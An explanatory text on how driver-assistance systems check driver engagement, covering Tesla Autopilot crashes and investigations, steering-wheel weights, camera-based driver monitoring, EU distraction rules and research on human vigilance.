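On the morning of March 23, 2018, the Mountain View driver was on his way to work on US Highway 101. Autopilot had been on for nearly 19 minutes. About six seconds before the crash, Autosteer turned his Tesla Model X left into the paved triangle between the highway and an exit lane. Two seconds later, the car no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began accelerating towards its set speed of 75 mph. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph.

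The driver didn't brake or steer, and he died in hospital. The NTSB found that a game was active on his phone and had most likely distracted him. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier, and the NTSB thought he would most likely have survived if the highway authority had replaced the cushion.

Autosteer detected no torque from the driver in the final six seconds, and none for about 26 seconds in total during the last minute. His hands might have been resting on the wheel too lightly to register, but the system classified them as off the wheel and still gave no warning. It had given two visual reminders and one audible warning earlier in the trip, all more than 15 minutes before the crash.

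A shorter timer might not have saved him. Even with the UN's 15-second limit, a timer that started when the torque stopped would not have produced a reminder between the car's turn to the left and the impact. It might have prompted him earlier in the last minute, if one of the gaps was long enough, but he could have touched the wheel and gone back to his game. After the crash, Tesla introduced a timer that varied with speed, from 60 seconds at 25 mph to 10 seconds at 90 mph. The NTSB thought this was still too slow to prevent most crashes, which develop within seconds.

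On two earlier trips, on February 27 and March 19, Autosteer also turned the car left, apparently near the same spot. Both times the car registered the driver's hands on the wheel, and he steered back within two seconds. On March 19 he texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly taken him into the median again. He therefore knew about the danger and could deal with it when he was paying attention. Holding the wheel may have helped him react, or he may have been holding it because he was already watching that stretch of road.

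The NTSB concluded that torque is an "ineffective surrogate measure of driver engagement", because driving is mostly a visual task and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking. After Williston it had asked six carmakers to find a better measure, and only Tesla had not officially replied. It now asked SAE and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to develop performance standards for monitoring drivers of Level 2 cars, and wanted NHTSA to make them compulsory. ISO's specification *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) covers the same subject but gives guidance rather than technical requirements.

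### The $199 weight

Some Tesla owners called the reminders "nags" and bought a device to stop them. The Autopilot Buddy cost $199 and attached to the steering wheel with magnets. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot ‘buddy’ hack to avoid ‘nag’ gets shut down by NHTSA* describes it as simply a weight made to fit the wheel. The seller claimed that it restored Autosteer to an earlier version with fewer alerts, and said drivers still had to keep their hands on the wheel. Fleishman (2018), in *Device That Fools Tesla’s Autopilot Is in Government’s Crosshairs*, found further disclaimers on the website, including one that the product was only for track use.

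On June 19, 2018, NHTSA (2018) announced that it had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. The agency treated the product as motor vehicle equipment, which it regulates, and gave the company until June 29 to certify that it had stopped marketing, selling and distributing the product in the US. According to Fleishman, by that afternoon the company was refusing orders from US residents on its website but still accepting them from elsewhere.

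The letter dealt with one seller but left the weakness in the sensor. In April 2021, testers at Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organization, put a weight on the steering wheel of a Tesla Model Y and had the car drive itself repeatedly along a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat. The car gave no warning that the seat was empty. The check was supposed to confirm that the driver was engaged, but it could not confirm that a driver was there, as with the Boston subway train whose controller had a cord around it.

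Consumer Reports ran the demonstration, which showed that a Tesla could travel with an empty driver's seat, after two men died in a Tesla near Houston and local police said nobody had been driving. The NTSB later concluded that the driver had been in his seat.

A carmaker can also remove the check. InsideEVs' *Tesla Receives Special Order From NHTSA Concerning Autopilot Probe* reports that NHTSA demanded information about an Autopilot configuration Tesla had introduced. When enabled, it let drivers use Autopilot for long periods without a prompt to apply torque.

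### Crashes with an engaged driver, according to the car

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit stationary emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 crashes in which the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, although the car had registered hands on the wheel. Available footage showed that the emergency scenes had been visible for an average of eight seconds. Nine of the 11 cars gave no engagement alert until the last minute before impact, and four gave none at all.

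The agency later reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path in 211 of them. In 109 of these, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
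| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked only in the last second. NHTSA noted that drivers crashed despite meeting Tesla's engagement criteria. Those criteria allowed minutes without torque, which makes the crashes less surprising, but the 11 crashes with hands on the wheel show that stricter timing alone would not have solved the problem.

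These figures don't measure how often an inattentive driver passes the check on an ordinary trip, because NHTSA studied only crashes. NHTSA rejected a simple comparison of crash rates between carmakers, since Tesla's cars report crashes automatically and most competitors' cars don't. It relied on how the crashes happened and on tests of the systems, and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak engagement checks with automation that drivers could use in many conditions.

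Applying too much torque also caused problems. Among the 446 crashes NHTSA reviewed in more detail, it found 55 in which the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer accidentally by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the car crashed within five seconds. A driver therefore had to apply enough torque to satisfy the check but not enough to switch off Autosteer, much as a Tangara driver had to hold his pedal in the middle. NHTSA didn't establish how many of the 55 drivers were responding to a reminder. It criticized Autosteer for resisting manual steering and then switching off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved. The competing systems it tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically.

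### The 2023 recall

On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering about two million US cars, nearly every one it had built with Autopilot. In the filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". AgriNews (2023) reports that Tesla still disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion that the monitoring was defective.

The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent and added checks when the driver turned Autosteer on, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. A driver who repeatedly failed to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility" would eventually lose the use of Autosteer, according to the recall text quoted by Teslarati, a Tesla news site. These changes affected the decision rule and the consequences of failing, but a weight on the wheel could still produce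 torque.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened a new one to assess whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

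NHTSA's own test is better evidence of whether the update worked than the twenty crashes among two million cars, which don't show that it failed, since it might have prevented others. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes the agency's finding that, with the cabin camera covered, it could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Covering the camera forces the car to rely on torque.

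By January 28, 2026, Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is an excellent rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers of the updated cars pay more attention.

### Wheel weights and the criminal law

In December 2022, police near Bamberg, Germany, followed a Tesla along a motorway for about 15 minutes while its driver ignored their signals to stop. They said he was leaning back with his eyes closed and his hands off the wheel, and that they later found a steering-wheel weight in the footwell. They also suspected he had taken drugs. The weight would explain how the car kept going without his hands on the wheel, but finding it doesn't prove he had used it on that trip.

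All About Industries' *China clarifies regulations and liability issues for assistance systems* reports that in September 2025 a drunk driver in China named Wang used an "Autopilot Buddy" on the steering wheel to trick his car's Level 2 system and fell asleep. eNCA's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* describes him as asleep at the wheel, but Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that the top court's ruling holds drivers liable even if they leave the driver's seat.

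On February 13, 2026, the Supreme People's Court made the case a guiding case, which courts across China should follow. MLex's *China 'guiding case' sets criminal liability for intoxicated drivers using assisted driving* (2026) describes it as the court's first account of how to determine criminal liability when a driver uses assisted driving. The court held that the person who turns on assisted driving is still the driver. According to ECNS's *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving activated* (2026), the court also noted that some drivers had fitted unauthorized devices to get around safety monitoring.

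The ruling prevents drivers from arguing in their defence that the car was driving and had registered them as engaged. It may also deter people from buying weights. But it makes a sleeping driver legally responsible for the car without putting him in control of it, and courts usually learn of a weight only after the police have stopped the car or it has crashed.

China's new technical standard, which All About Industries reports alongside the ruling, covers Levels 3 and 4, at which the driver doesn't have to supervise continuously, so it wouldn't apply to a car like Wang's. For Level 2, the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard in September 2025, with a proposed start in 2027. It would require cars to check where the driver is looking as well as whether he is holding the wheel.

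## Eyes on the road: camera-based driver monitoring

A camera pointed at the driver's face can measure where he is looking and whether his eyes are open, which a torque sensor can't. Carmakers use such cameras in driver monitoring systems, whose software estimates whether the driver is awake and watching the road. Some systems only warn him, while others also control whether the car keeps steering itself when his hands are off the wheel.

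### From a face to a warning

A typical system works like this:

1. Small lamps shine near-infrared light on the driver's face. He can't see it, so it doesn't dazzle him at night. A camera sensitive to this light takes dozens of images a second.
2. Software finds the face in each image and marks landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the eyelids.
3. From the landmarks, the software works out the head pose, which is how far the driver has turned, nodded or tilted his head.
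4. It locates the pupils and combines their position with the head pose to estimate the direction of gaze.
5. It maps that direction to a zone of the cabin, such as the windscreen, a mirror or the driver's lap.
6. It also measures how much of each eye the eyelid covers.
7. Timers run while the gaze stays in the wrong zone or the eyes stay closed. When a timer runs out, the car shows a warning and adds a sound or vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, some cars slow down or stop assisting.

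An error early in this chain affects everything after it. A five-degree error in the estimated gaze shifts the point where it meets a dashboard 70 cm away by about 6 cm, which can be enough for the software to confuse the top of a screen with the bottom of the windscreen. If the software can't find the pupils, it can still use the head pose, but a driver can face the road while reading a phone in his lap.

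Rezaei and Azarmi (2025) argue in *Driver-Net* that eye tracking alone may not capture whether a driver is ready to take over from an automated car. Their system uses three cameras to follow the driver's head, hands and posture. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, it classified drivers as ready or not ready with up to 95.8% accuracy. Such a system might detect that a driver had slumped sideways even if it couldn't find his eyes. But we can't tell from its accuracy in a simulator how many of its alarms would be right on the road, where drivers are awake nearly all the time.

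### Measuring closed eyes

Everyone's eyes close several times a minute, so the software has to distinguish blinking from drowsiness. The best-known measure is PERCLOS, short for "percentage of eyelid closure", which US researchers developed in the 1990s. It is the share of a period, often one minute, during which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils:

PERCLOS = 100 × (seconds with eyes at least 80% closed) / (seconds in the period)

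Suppose a rested driver blinks 15 times a minute, and each blink keeps his eyes at least 80% closed for a tenth of a second. That adds up to 1.5 seconds per minute, so his PERCLOS is 2.5%. If he becomes drowsy and his eyes also droop shut eight times a minute for a second each, the total is 9.5 seconds and his PERCLOS is about 16%. A system with a threshold of 15% would then warn him.

PERCLOS works for detecting gradual drowsiness, but it reacts late when a driver suddenly falls asleep. If the rested driver's PERCLOS started at 2.5%, his eyes would have to stay closed for about seven and a half seconds before it reached 15%. At 100 km/h, his car would travel more than 200 metres in that time. Designers therefore need a second timer for a single long closure. Squinting into a low sun can also register as drowsiness, and PERCLOS misses the lapses that some people have with their eyes open.

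### The European limits on looking down

European law treats distraction and drowsiness separately. Rezaei and Azarmi note that the EU has required a drowsiness warning in new vehicles since July 2024. A distraction warning became compulsory for new types of vehicle on July 7, 2024, according to the UK Government. It became compulsory for all new cars, vans, lorries and buses on July 7, 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation.

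The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023), the text that became Regulation 2023/2590, define the zone where a driver must not look for too long. The zone lies below a plane that slopes down from the driver's eyes at 30 degrees, and by default it excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10-degree margin around them. It usually includes the driver's lap, the gear lever and the passenger's footwell.

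The car must warn a driver who looks into this zone for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or for more than 6 seconds at 20 km/h or above. Manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds in conditions that make the driver harder to monitor, if they declared those conditions in advance. The distances below follow from these limits.

| Speed | Time limit | Distance covered | Distance with the extra 1.5 s |
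|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 s | 33 m | 42 m |
| 49 km/h | 6 s | 82 m | 102 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m | 69 m |
| 120 km/h | 3.5 s | 117 m | 167 m |

These limits are far stricter than the UN's hands-on timings for lane keeping. They might have helped in many of the Autopilot crashes NHTSA examined. In more than half of those with visibility data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, so if the drivers were looking down, a warning after 3.5 seconds would have left some of them time to brake.

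The rule covers where the driver looks, but not what he looks at. If he stares out of a side window, or watches a video on a phone fixed to the windscreen, he isn't looking into the zone and the car doesn't have to warn him. The rule also targets single long glances, so a driver who keeps looking back and forth between the road and his phone may take in little of either without reaching the limit.

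Even when the system works, it only has to warn the driver. The warning must be visual and either audible or felt, and it may intensify if he keeps looking down. The driver can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time he starts the car. The car may also switch it off automatically while a Level 2 system is steering and controlling the speed, if that system has "an appropriate driver monitoring system". The annexes don't define "appropriate", so for a driver using such a system, the quality of the check depends on the rules for driving assistance, such as the hands-on timings.

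Other countries may soon apply the same limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025), the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted a version based on the EU rule at its March 2026 session.

### How a system passes the test

To get a vehicle approved, the manufacturer must show that the warning works when a test driver looks at up to 14 places in the cabin, including both knees, the glove box and the infotainment screen. The driver looks at each place once at a lower speed and once at a higher one. If no warning comes, the testers may repeat that measurement twice, and the system fails only if it misses both repeats.

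This procedure catches permanent blind spots but tolerates random misses. A system that randomly misses one long glance in five has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of missing the same place three times in a row. Over 28 measurements (14 places at two speeds), it would pass the whole test about 80% of the time. A system that never detects a glance at the driver's left knee, perhaps because the steering wheel blocks the camera, would fail every time.

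The test can also be easy because, by default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. The manufacturer can choose a more difficult face. It must also submit evidence from trials with a representative group of drivers and tell the approval authority which conditions degrade the system, but the authority can still approve a system that doesn't work for a driver in sunglasses.

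Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, goes further. Its ratings are voluntary, but carmakers want high ones. Under the protocol it introduced in 2023, a camera system had to work when the driver wore clear glasses or sunglasses that let through more than 70% of visible light. Very dark sunglasses, a face mask or a hat could degrade the system, but the car then had to alert the driver. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) contains the current criteria, which took effect in January. The accompanying *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has tests for warnings, for interventions by the car and for a system that isn't functioning, as well as a road evaluation and an appendix on the accessories that testers use to obscure the driver's face.

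Telling a driver that the camera can't monitor him is useful if he is awake and wants to be monitored, but less useful if he wore sunglasses so that he could sleep undetected.

### Why most drowsiness alarms are false

Because drivers are rarely drowsy, most alarms can be false here too. Suppose that a driver is drowsy in 1% of minutes, and that the system detects 90% of those minutes but also flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 minutes of driving, the results would be:

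| | Drowsy | Not drowsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right. In general, if p is the share of minutes in which the driver is drowsy, d the share of those that the system detects and f the share of other minutes that it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Better detection would hardly help, because even if the system caught every drowsy minute, only about 17% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of correct alarms to about 65%. An alert driver would also hear a false alarm about once every three hours and twenty minutes instead of three times an hour, which would make the system much less annoying.

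A system can reduce false alarms by waiting for two flagged minutes in a row before it warns the driver. If errors in successive minutes were independent, this would lower the false-alarm rate to 0.25% and the detection rate to 81%, and about 77% of alarms would be correct. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the software mistook a driver's narrow eyes for half-closed ones, it would probably do so again in the next minute. The system would then keep warning him while working well for most other people, and he would have a good reason to switch it off.

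The EU rule for distraction warnings tells designers to minimize false alarms but sets no maximum rate.

### How well cars check their drivers

A camera's usefulness depends on how the car responds to what it detects. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organization, rates Level 2 systems on their safeguards. Its testers check whether the car monitors the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly its warnings escalate, and whether it slows down and calls for help if the driver doesn't respond. They also check whether the system makes the driver take part in lane changes and steering, and whether it does not operate when the driver has unfastened the seat belt or switched off automatic emergency braking.

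In its first ratings, in March 2024, IIHS assessed 14 systems and gave none its top rating of "good". A Lexus system was "acceptable", systems from General Motors and Nissan were "marginal", and the other 11 were "poor", including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving and Ford's BlueCruise. BlueCruise was rated "poor" even though it has an infrared camera pointed at the driver, so having a camera isn't enough to earn a better rating. The ratings measure how a system is designed, not how often cars with that system crash.

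BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on Ford-approved highways, so it has to monitor them with a camera instead of the torque sensing used in other cars. On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a car stopped in a lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing that car's driver. On March 3, another Mach-E hit stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and two people died. The NTSB found that BlueCruise had been on in both crashes. Pennsylvania prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence.

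According to NHTSA's investigation of BlueCruise, Ford designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects detected when the car is travelling at 62 mph or more, so that it wouldn't brake for things that aren't there. At those speeds, the driver was the main protection against hitting a stopped car. At 70 mph, a car covers about 110 metres in the 3.5 seconds a driver can look down before EU rules require a warning.

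The Philadelphia charges also suggest that a camera may miss drunkenness, since a drunk driver can keep his eyes open and on the road.

### Asleep on Highway 1

On the afternoon of July 5, 2026, Carleigh King's family was driving between Golden and Revelstoke in British Columbia when they passed a Tesla whose driver appeared to be asleep. King filmed the driver from the back seat of her family's car. She told Global News (*‘Mind-blowing’: Video reportedly shows driver asleep in self-driving Tesla on B.C. highway*) that they slowed down for another look, decided the woman was "definitely asleep", and called the police. She said there were two children in the Tesla.

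King's account and video, the best evidence of what happened, make it likely that the driver was asleep, though a video from a passing car can't prove it. MobileSyrup's *RCMP investigating B.C. Tesla driver who was seemingly asleep on the highway* reports that police confirmed they were investigating but had not corroborated that the children were present. MobileSyrup infers from the video that Full Self-Driving was on, which is plausible because something had to keep the car in its lane, but nobody has published data from the car.

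The driver was wearing large sunglasses, which Electrek's *Tesla driver caught asleep at 100 km/h* gives as the reason the car didn't stop her. Hughes (2026) gives the same explanation in the headline *Tesla FSD Foiled By Sunglasses On Driver Asleep At The Wheel*. The explanation rests mainly on Tesla's owner's manual, which, according to Electrek, says that camera monitoring "will not be activated" when sunglasses or a hat cover the driver's eyes, the camera is covered, the light is poor or the driver isn't looking forward. The car then relies on torque at the steering wheel.

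This makes the sunglasses a plausible cause but doesn't confirm it. Many dark lenses let near-infrared light through, and someone watching from another car can't tell whether a particular pair does. Electrek couldn't tell from the video whether the driver had attached a device to the wheel. If the car did switch to checking for torque on the wheel, something, such as the weight of her arm, may have supplied it, or she may have fallen asleep so recently that the car hadn't yet escalated its warnings. Neither Electrek nor MobileSyrup reports any comment from Tesla.

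The Star's *Sleeping at 104.6kph* (2025) describes a similar video from Oakland, California, in which a woman in sunglasses appeared to be dozing in a moving Tesla, with her head on a pillow, at 2 p.m. on August 22, 2025. Many drivers wear sunglasses on summer afternoons, so their presence in two such videos is weak evidence that sunglasses caused the monitoring to fail.

Police in British Columbia have since reported two more cases. According to B.C. RCMP's *Two witnesses help police ticket sleeping Tesla driver on Highway #1* (2026), two people in another car reported and filmed a woman who seemed to be asleep in her Tesla in North Vancouver on August 11. The police ticketed her, and both witnesses were willing to testify. B.C. RCMP's *Video shows police diverting from another call* (2026) says that on August 27 an officer on his way to a priority call passed a Tesla in rush-hour traffic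 near Langley. He saw that the man in the driver's seat had his eyes closed and both hands off the wheel, and gave up the call to deal with him.

If the officer could see that the man's eyes were closed, sunglasses probably weren't hiding them, so sunglasses can't easily explain every case. But a glimpse from a passing police car doesn't show how long his eyes had been closed or whether the Tesla was already warning him.

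The province's law applies regardless. Corporal Michael McLaughlin of the B.C. Highway Patrol told Global News that drivers must be awake and alert with a hand on the wheel, and that one caught sleeping could get a ticket of about $196 or just under $400, depending on the charge. He also told CBC News, according to MobileSyrup, that drivers could face criminal charges for dangerous driving.

### Plastic heads and boastful videos

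Nothing in British Columbia shows that a driver set out to trick the camera, whoever was to blame. Electrek reports that some Tesla owners in China trick it with miniature plastic heads, which cost about $30 and which the software mistakes for an attentive driver's face. MobileSyrup also mentions small plastic dolls. Neither article gives sales figures or an independent test, so they are better evidence that people sell and use the heads than that the heads work reliably in every model and software version.

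The claim is plausible because a driver monitoring system looks for the features of a face, and a model of a face has them. A system could also check for signs of life, such as natural blinking. The EU's test doesn't require this, since a living test driver sits in the seat throughout. The EU rule forbids a distraction warning system from identifying the driver and limits the data it may record. Checking for signs of life need not conflict with these privacy protections, but they may leave investigators with less evidence of who or what was in front of the camera.

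*Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) collects social media posts in which drivers appear to sleep, watch live television or type on a laptop while Full Self-Driving is on. One man films himself playing a game with a controller and claims to have "beat the eye tracking camera".

The posts are first-hand, but they come from people who want attention. The man with the controller may have evaded the camera for a whole trip or only for the length of the clip. Someone whose car locked him out of Full Self-Driving after ten seconds is less likely to post the result, so the videos don't show how often evasion works. They do show that some drivers are proud of getting past the check, and designers have to allow for such drivers.

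### When the better sensor fails

A plastic head causes a false pass, because the software detects a face and classifies it as attentive. Sunglasses or a covered camera leave the software without a usable view of the eyes. In each case, the car keeps driving without good evidence that anyone is watching the road.

According to Electrek, the camera has been Tesla's main check on drivers using Full Self-Driving since a software version released in 2024, with torque as the fallback. The fallback adds protection if the camera fails at random. But drivers can also make the camera fail, which leaves only the torque check, and those who want to sleep or play games have the most reason to do so.

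Suppose that the camera catches 90% of sleeping drivers when it has a view of their eyes, and that torque sensing alone catches 30%. The overall rate depends on how many sleeping drivers the camera can't monitor:

| Sleeping drivers whose eyes the camera can't monitor | Sleeping drivers the car catches |
|---|---|
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 30% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the fallback is worse than the main sensor. In a test where one driver in ten wears dark glasses, the system would score 84%. If a driver knows about the fallback and deliberately triggers it, the system is only as good as torque sensing, as in NHTSA's test of recalled Teslas with the cabin camera covered.

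Tesla also has a drowsiness warning that uses the camera to look for signs such as yawning and long blinks. Electrek notes that it too depends on a view of the eyes, and that after a recent update the car suggests turning on Full Self-Driving when it detects signs of drowsiness. A tired driver may well be safer with the car steering, at least for the next few minutes, but he would then be supervising a system that requires an alert driver.

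The obvious alternative is to disable driver assistance when the car can't monitor the driver. Many cars already do this when the driver isn't wearing a seat belt. The main objection is that most drivers in sunglasses are awake, and those heading into a low sun need them to see the road. Disabling assistance would take it away from careful drivers, some of whom would drive more safely with it. Withdrawing it suddenly mid-trip could also be dangerous, especially if the driver really is asleep.

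These objections are stronger against switching assistance off than against refusing to switch it on. Before it starts to assist, a car could check that its camera can read the driver's eyes, while he is still driving and can change his glasses. If it lost sight of his eyes later, it could warn him, allow a short time to fix the problem and then slow down. Similarly, when positive train control fails during a trip on a US railroad, the train may usually continue only at reduced speed.

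European rules for distraction warnings require the car to display a failure warning if the camera receives no light at all. If the camera works but can't make out enough of the driver's face, the manufacturer only has to inform the driver of this limitation, which it can do in the written instructions. A driver in dark sunglasses could therefore have no working distraction warning and get no notice of this on the dashboard.

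Software can also be designed to detect when its own classification may be wrong. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that combines video of the driver with measurements of heart rate and the electrical activity of the skin. The system classifies the demand on the driver as low or high, and a second program estimates the probability that this classification is right. If the probability is too low, the system can withhold the classification and treat the situation as a reason for a warning.

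The right cut-off depends on what each mistake costs. Let r be the probability that a reassuring answer is right, M the cost of missing a driver in trouble and W the cost of an unnecessary warning. In a simplified version of their calculation, the system should accept the answer only if the expected cost of a miss is lower than the cost of a warning:

(1 − r)M < W, or r > 1 − W/M

If missing an inattentive driver is 20 times as bad as giving a warning, the system should treat the driver as attentive only when it is more than 95% sure. It would often be less sure than that about a driver in opaque sunglasses, and would have to give a warning without knowing whether the driver was attentive.

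In tests by Qiu and colleagues, the system wrongly passed 17.37% of high-demand cases as low, and withholding doubtful answers cut that share to about 5%. The figures don't carry over to a Tesla, because detecting high demand isn't the same as detecting sleep and few drivers wear skin sensors. The cut-off also drifted when the researchers applied it to groups of drivers unlike those they had used to set it, so the system would be overconfident for some drivers and warn others too often.

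## Attention: why a person who is watching may still miss the event

Even a camera that always has the driver's eyes in view measures only his gaze. A driver who is planning dinner can look straight at the brake lights ahead without noticing them. Another driver may notice them but do nothing because he expects the car to brake for him. He is paying attention but isn't ready to act. An engagement check that measures gaze will pass both drivers.

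### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, observers on long British flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

For *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had subjects watch a clock hand that moved one step a second. About 12 times in half an hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, the hand jumped two steps and the subject had to press a button. At that rate, a two-hour session contained about 48 double jumps among roughly 7,200 movements, or one in 150.

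*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on monitoring by tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Looking away from the clock may explain some of the decline among Mackworth's subjects, but it can't explain all of it. People who listen for a faint sound show the same decline, and they can't miss the sound by looking in the wrong direction.

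Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The telephone call result gives some support to designers who hope that an alerter's buzzer will revive a driver whose attention is flagging, but a buzzer that sounds 90 times an hour lacks the surprise of a call.

### Tired, bored or elsewhere

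Psychologists have three main explanations for the decline. Monitoring may be hard work that uses up mental resources faster than a person can restore them. It may provide so little stimulation that the person becomes less alert. Or the person's mind may wander, so that they stop monitoring for seconds or minutes at a time.

A more demanding task should make detection decline faster if the cause is depleted resources, but more slowly if the cause is low stimulation. The National Academies chapter reports evidence for both explanations. Detection declines faster when events come faster, even if the same share of them are signals, and in one experiment people who had to watch three displays at once got worse from the first signal. But in other experiments people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. In later work, extra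 mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level. Low stimulation is therefore a more plausible cause of the decline in a driver on an empty motorway in a car that steers itself than in an operator watching many busy screens.

Mind-wandering is harder to test because it can look like other problems. Psychologists usually measure how well someone distinguishes signals from other events by

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

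where H is the share of signals he reports, F is the share of other events he wrongly reports as signals, and z(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. In this invented example, detection falls from 84% to 69% for three different reasons:

| | Signals reported | False reports | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 |
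| Later: he reports only when he is surer | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 |
| Later: he distinguishes signals less well | 69% | 2.3% | 2.5 |
| Later: his mind is elsewhere 18% of the time | 69% | 1.9% | 2.6 |

An experimenter could tell the last two rows apart only by distinguishing 23 false reports in a thousand events from 19. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University in Canada, describes a similar difficulty across the research as a whole. Experiments in the 1960s produced conflicting results on whether observers became more reluctant to report signals or worse at distinguishing them from non-signals, and the question is still disputed because false reports are so rare in many studies. The review adds that observers who stop paying attention for part of a watch could produce results that look like a mixture of the two.

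One group of experiments suggests that people take breaks when they can. Observers could rest between events that came at regular intervals, but they performed worse when the experimenters made the timing irregular and they had to watch continuously.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Mackworth's subjects had to detect a signal and press a button. The supervisor of an automated process also has to work out what has gone wrong and fix it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes people worse at this job while leaving them responsible for it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

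1. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable.
2. They can't automate all of it, so they leave the operator with the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. He also has to monitor the machine and take over if it fails.
3. People can't monitor effectively for long when very little happens. Citing Mackworth's work, Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour.
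4. Taking over requires practised skills and an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. An operator who only monitors gets little practice and has less reason to keep the picture current.
5. He has to take over when something is wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual.

The more reliable the machine is, the less prepared its operator will be when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

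She also considered the obvious remedies. An alarm can alert the operator to a fault, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. A manager can make the operator write down readings at regular intervals, but people can copy out numbers without noticing what they are. A logbook used this way is an engagement check, and it can give a false pass even when every reading is filled in.

The third premise is the weakest because it applies laboratory results about faint signals to operators whose machines may fail in obvious ways. The fourth applies more to operators who rarely touch the controls than to motorists who still drive by hand on most trips.

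Even if every premise is true, better automation can make the whole system safer. Suppose a machine makes 100 dangerous errors in a million kilometres and its supervisor misses 5% of them, which leads to five crashes. If a better machine makes ten errors but its supervisor grows complacent and misses 30%, there are three crashes. If he misses 60%, there are six, which is worse than before. A designer therefore can't assume the supervisor will stay as good as he was, and can only find out how much worse he gets by measuring it.

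### Eyes on the obstacle, hands on the wheel

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known attempt to measure this in cars, three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 drivers, all employees of Volvo Cars. Each driver sat in a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The driver then had about three seconds before reaching the object, though it had been briefly visible from further back.

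In the first experiment, the Volvo braked for the object automatically, and the 30 drivers got no reminders to watch the road. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the car reached the object.

The other two experiments involved 76 drivers, and this time the car would not brake. A researcher in the back seat watched a video of each driver's face and triggered a reminder if the driver looked away too much, so the results don't depend on how well software can track eyes. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual that explained their duty to supervise. The other 60 had half an hour of training, in which they learned that the car would not detect objects on the road.

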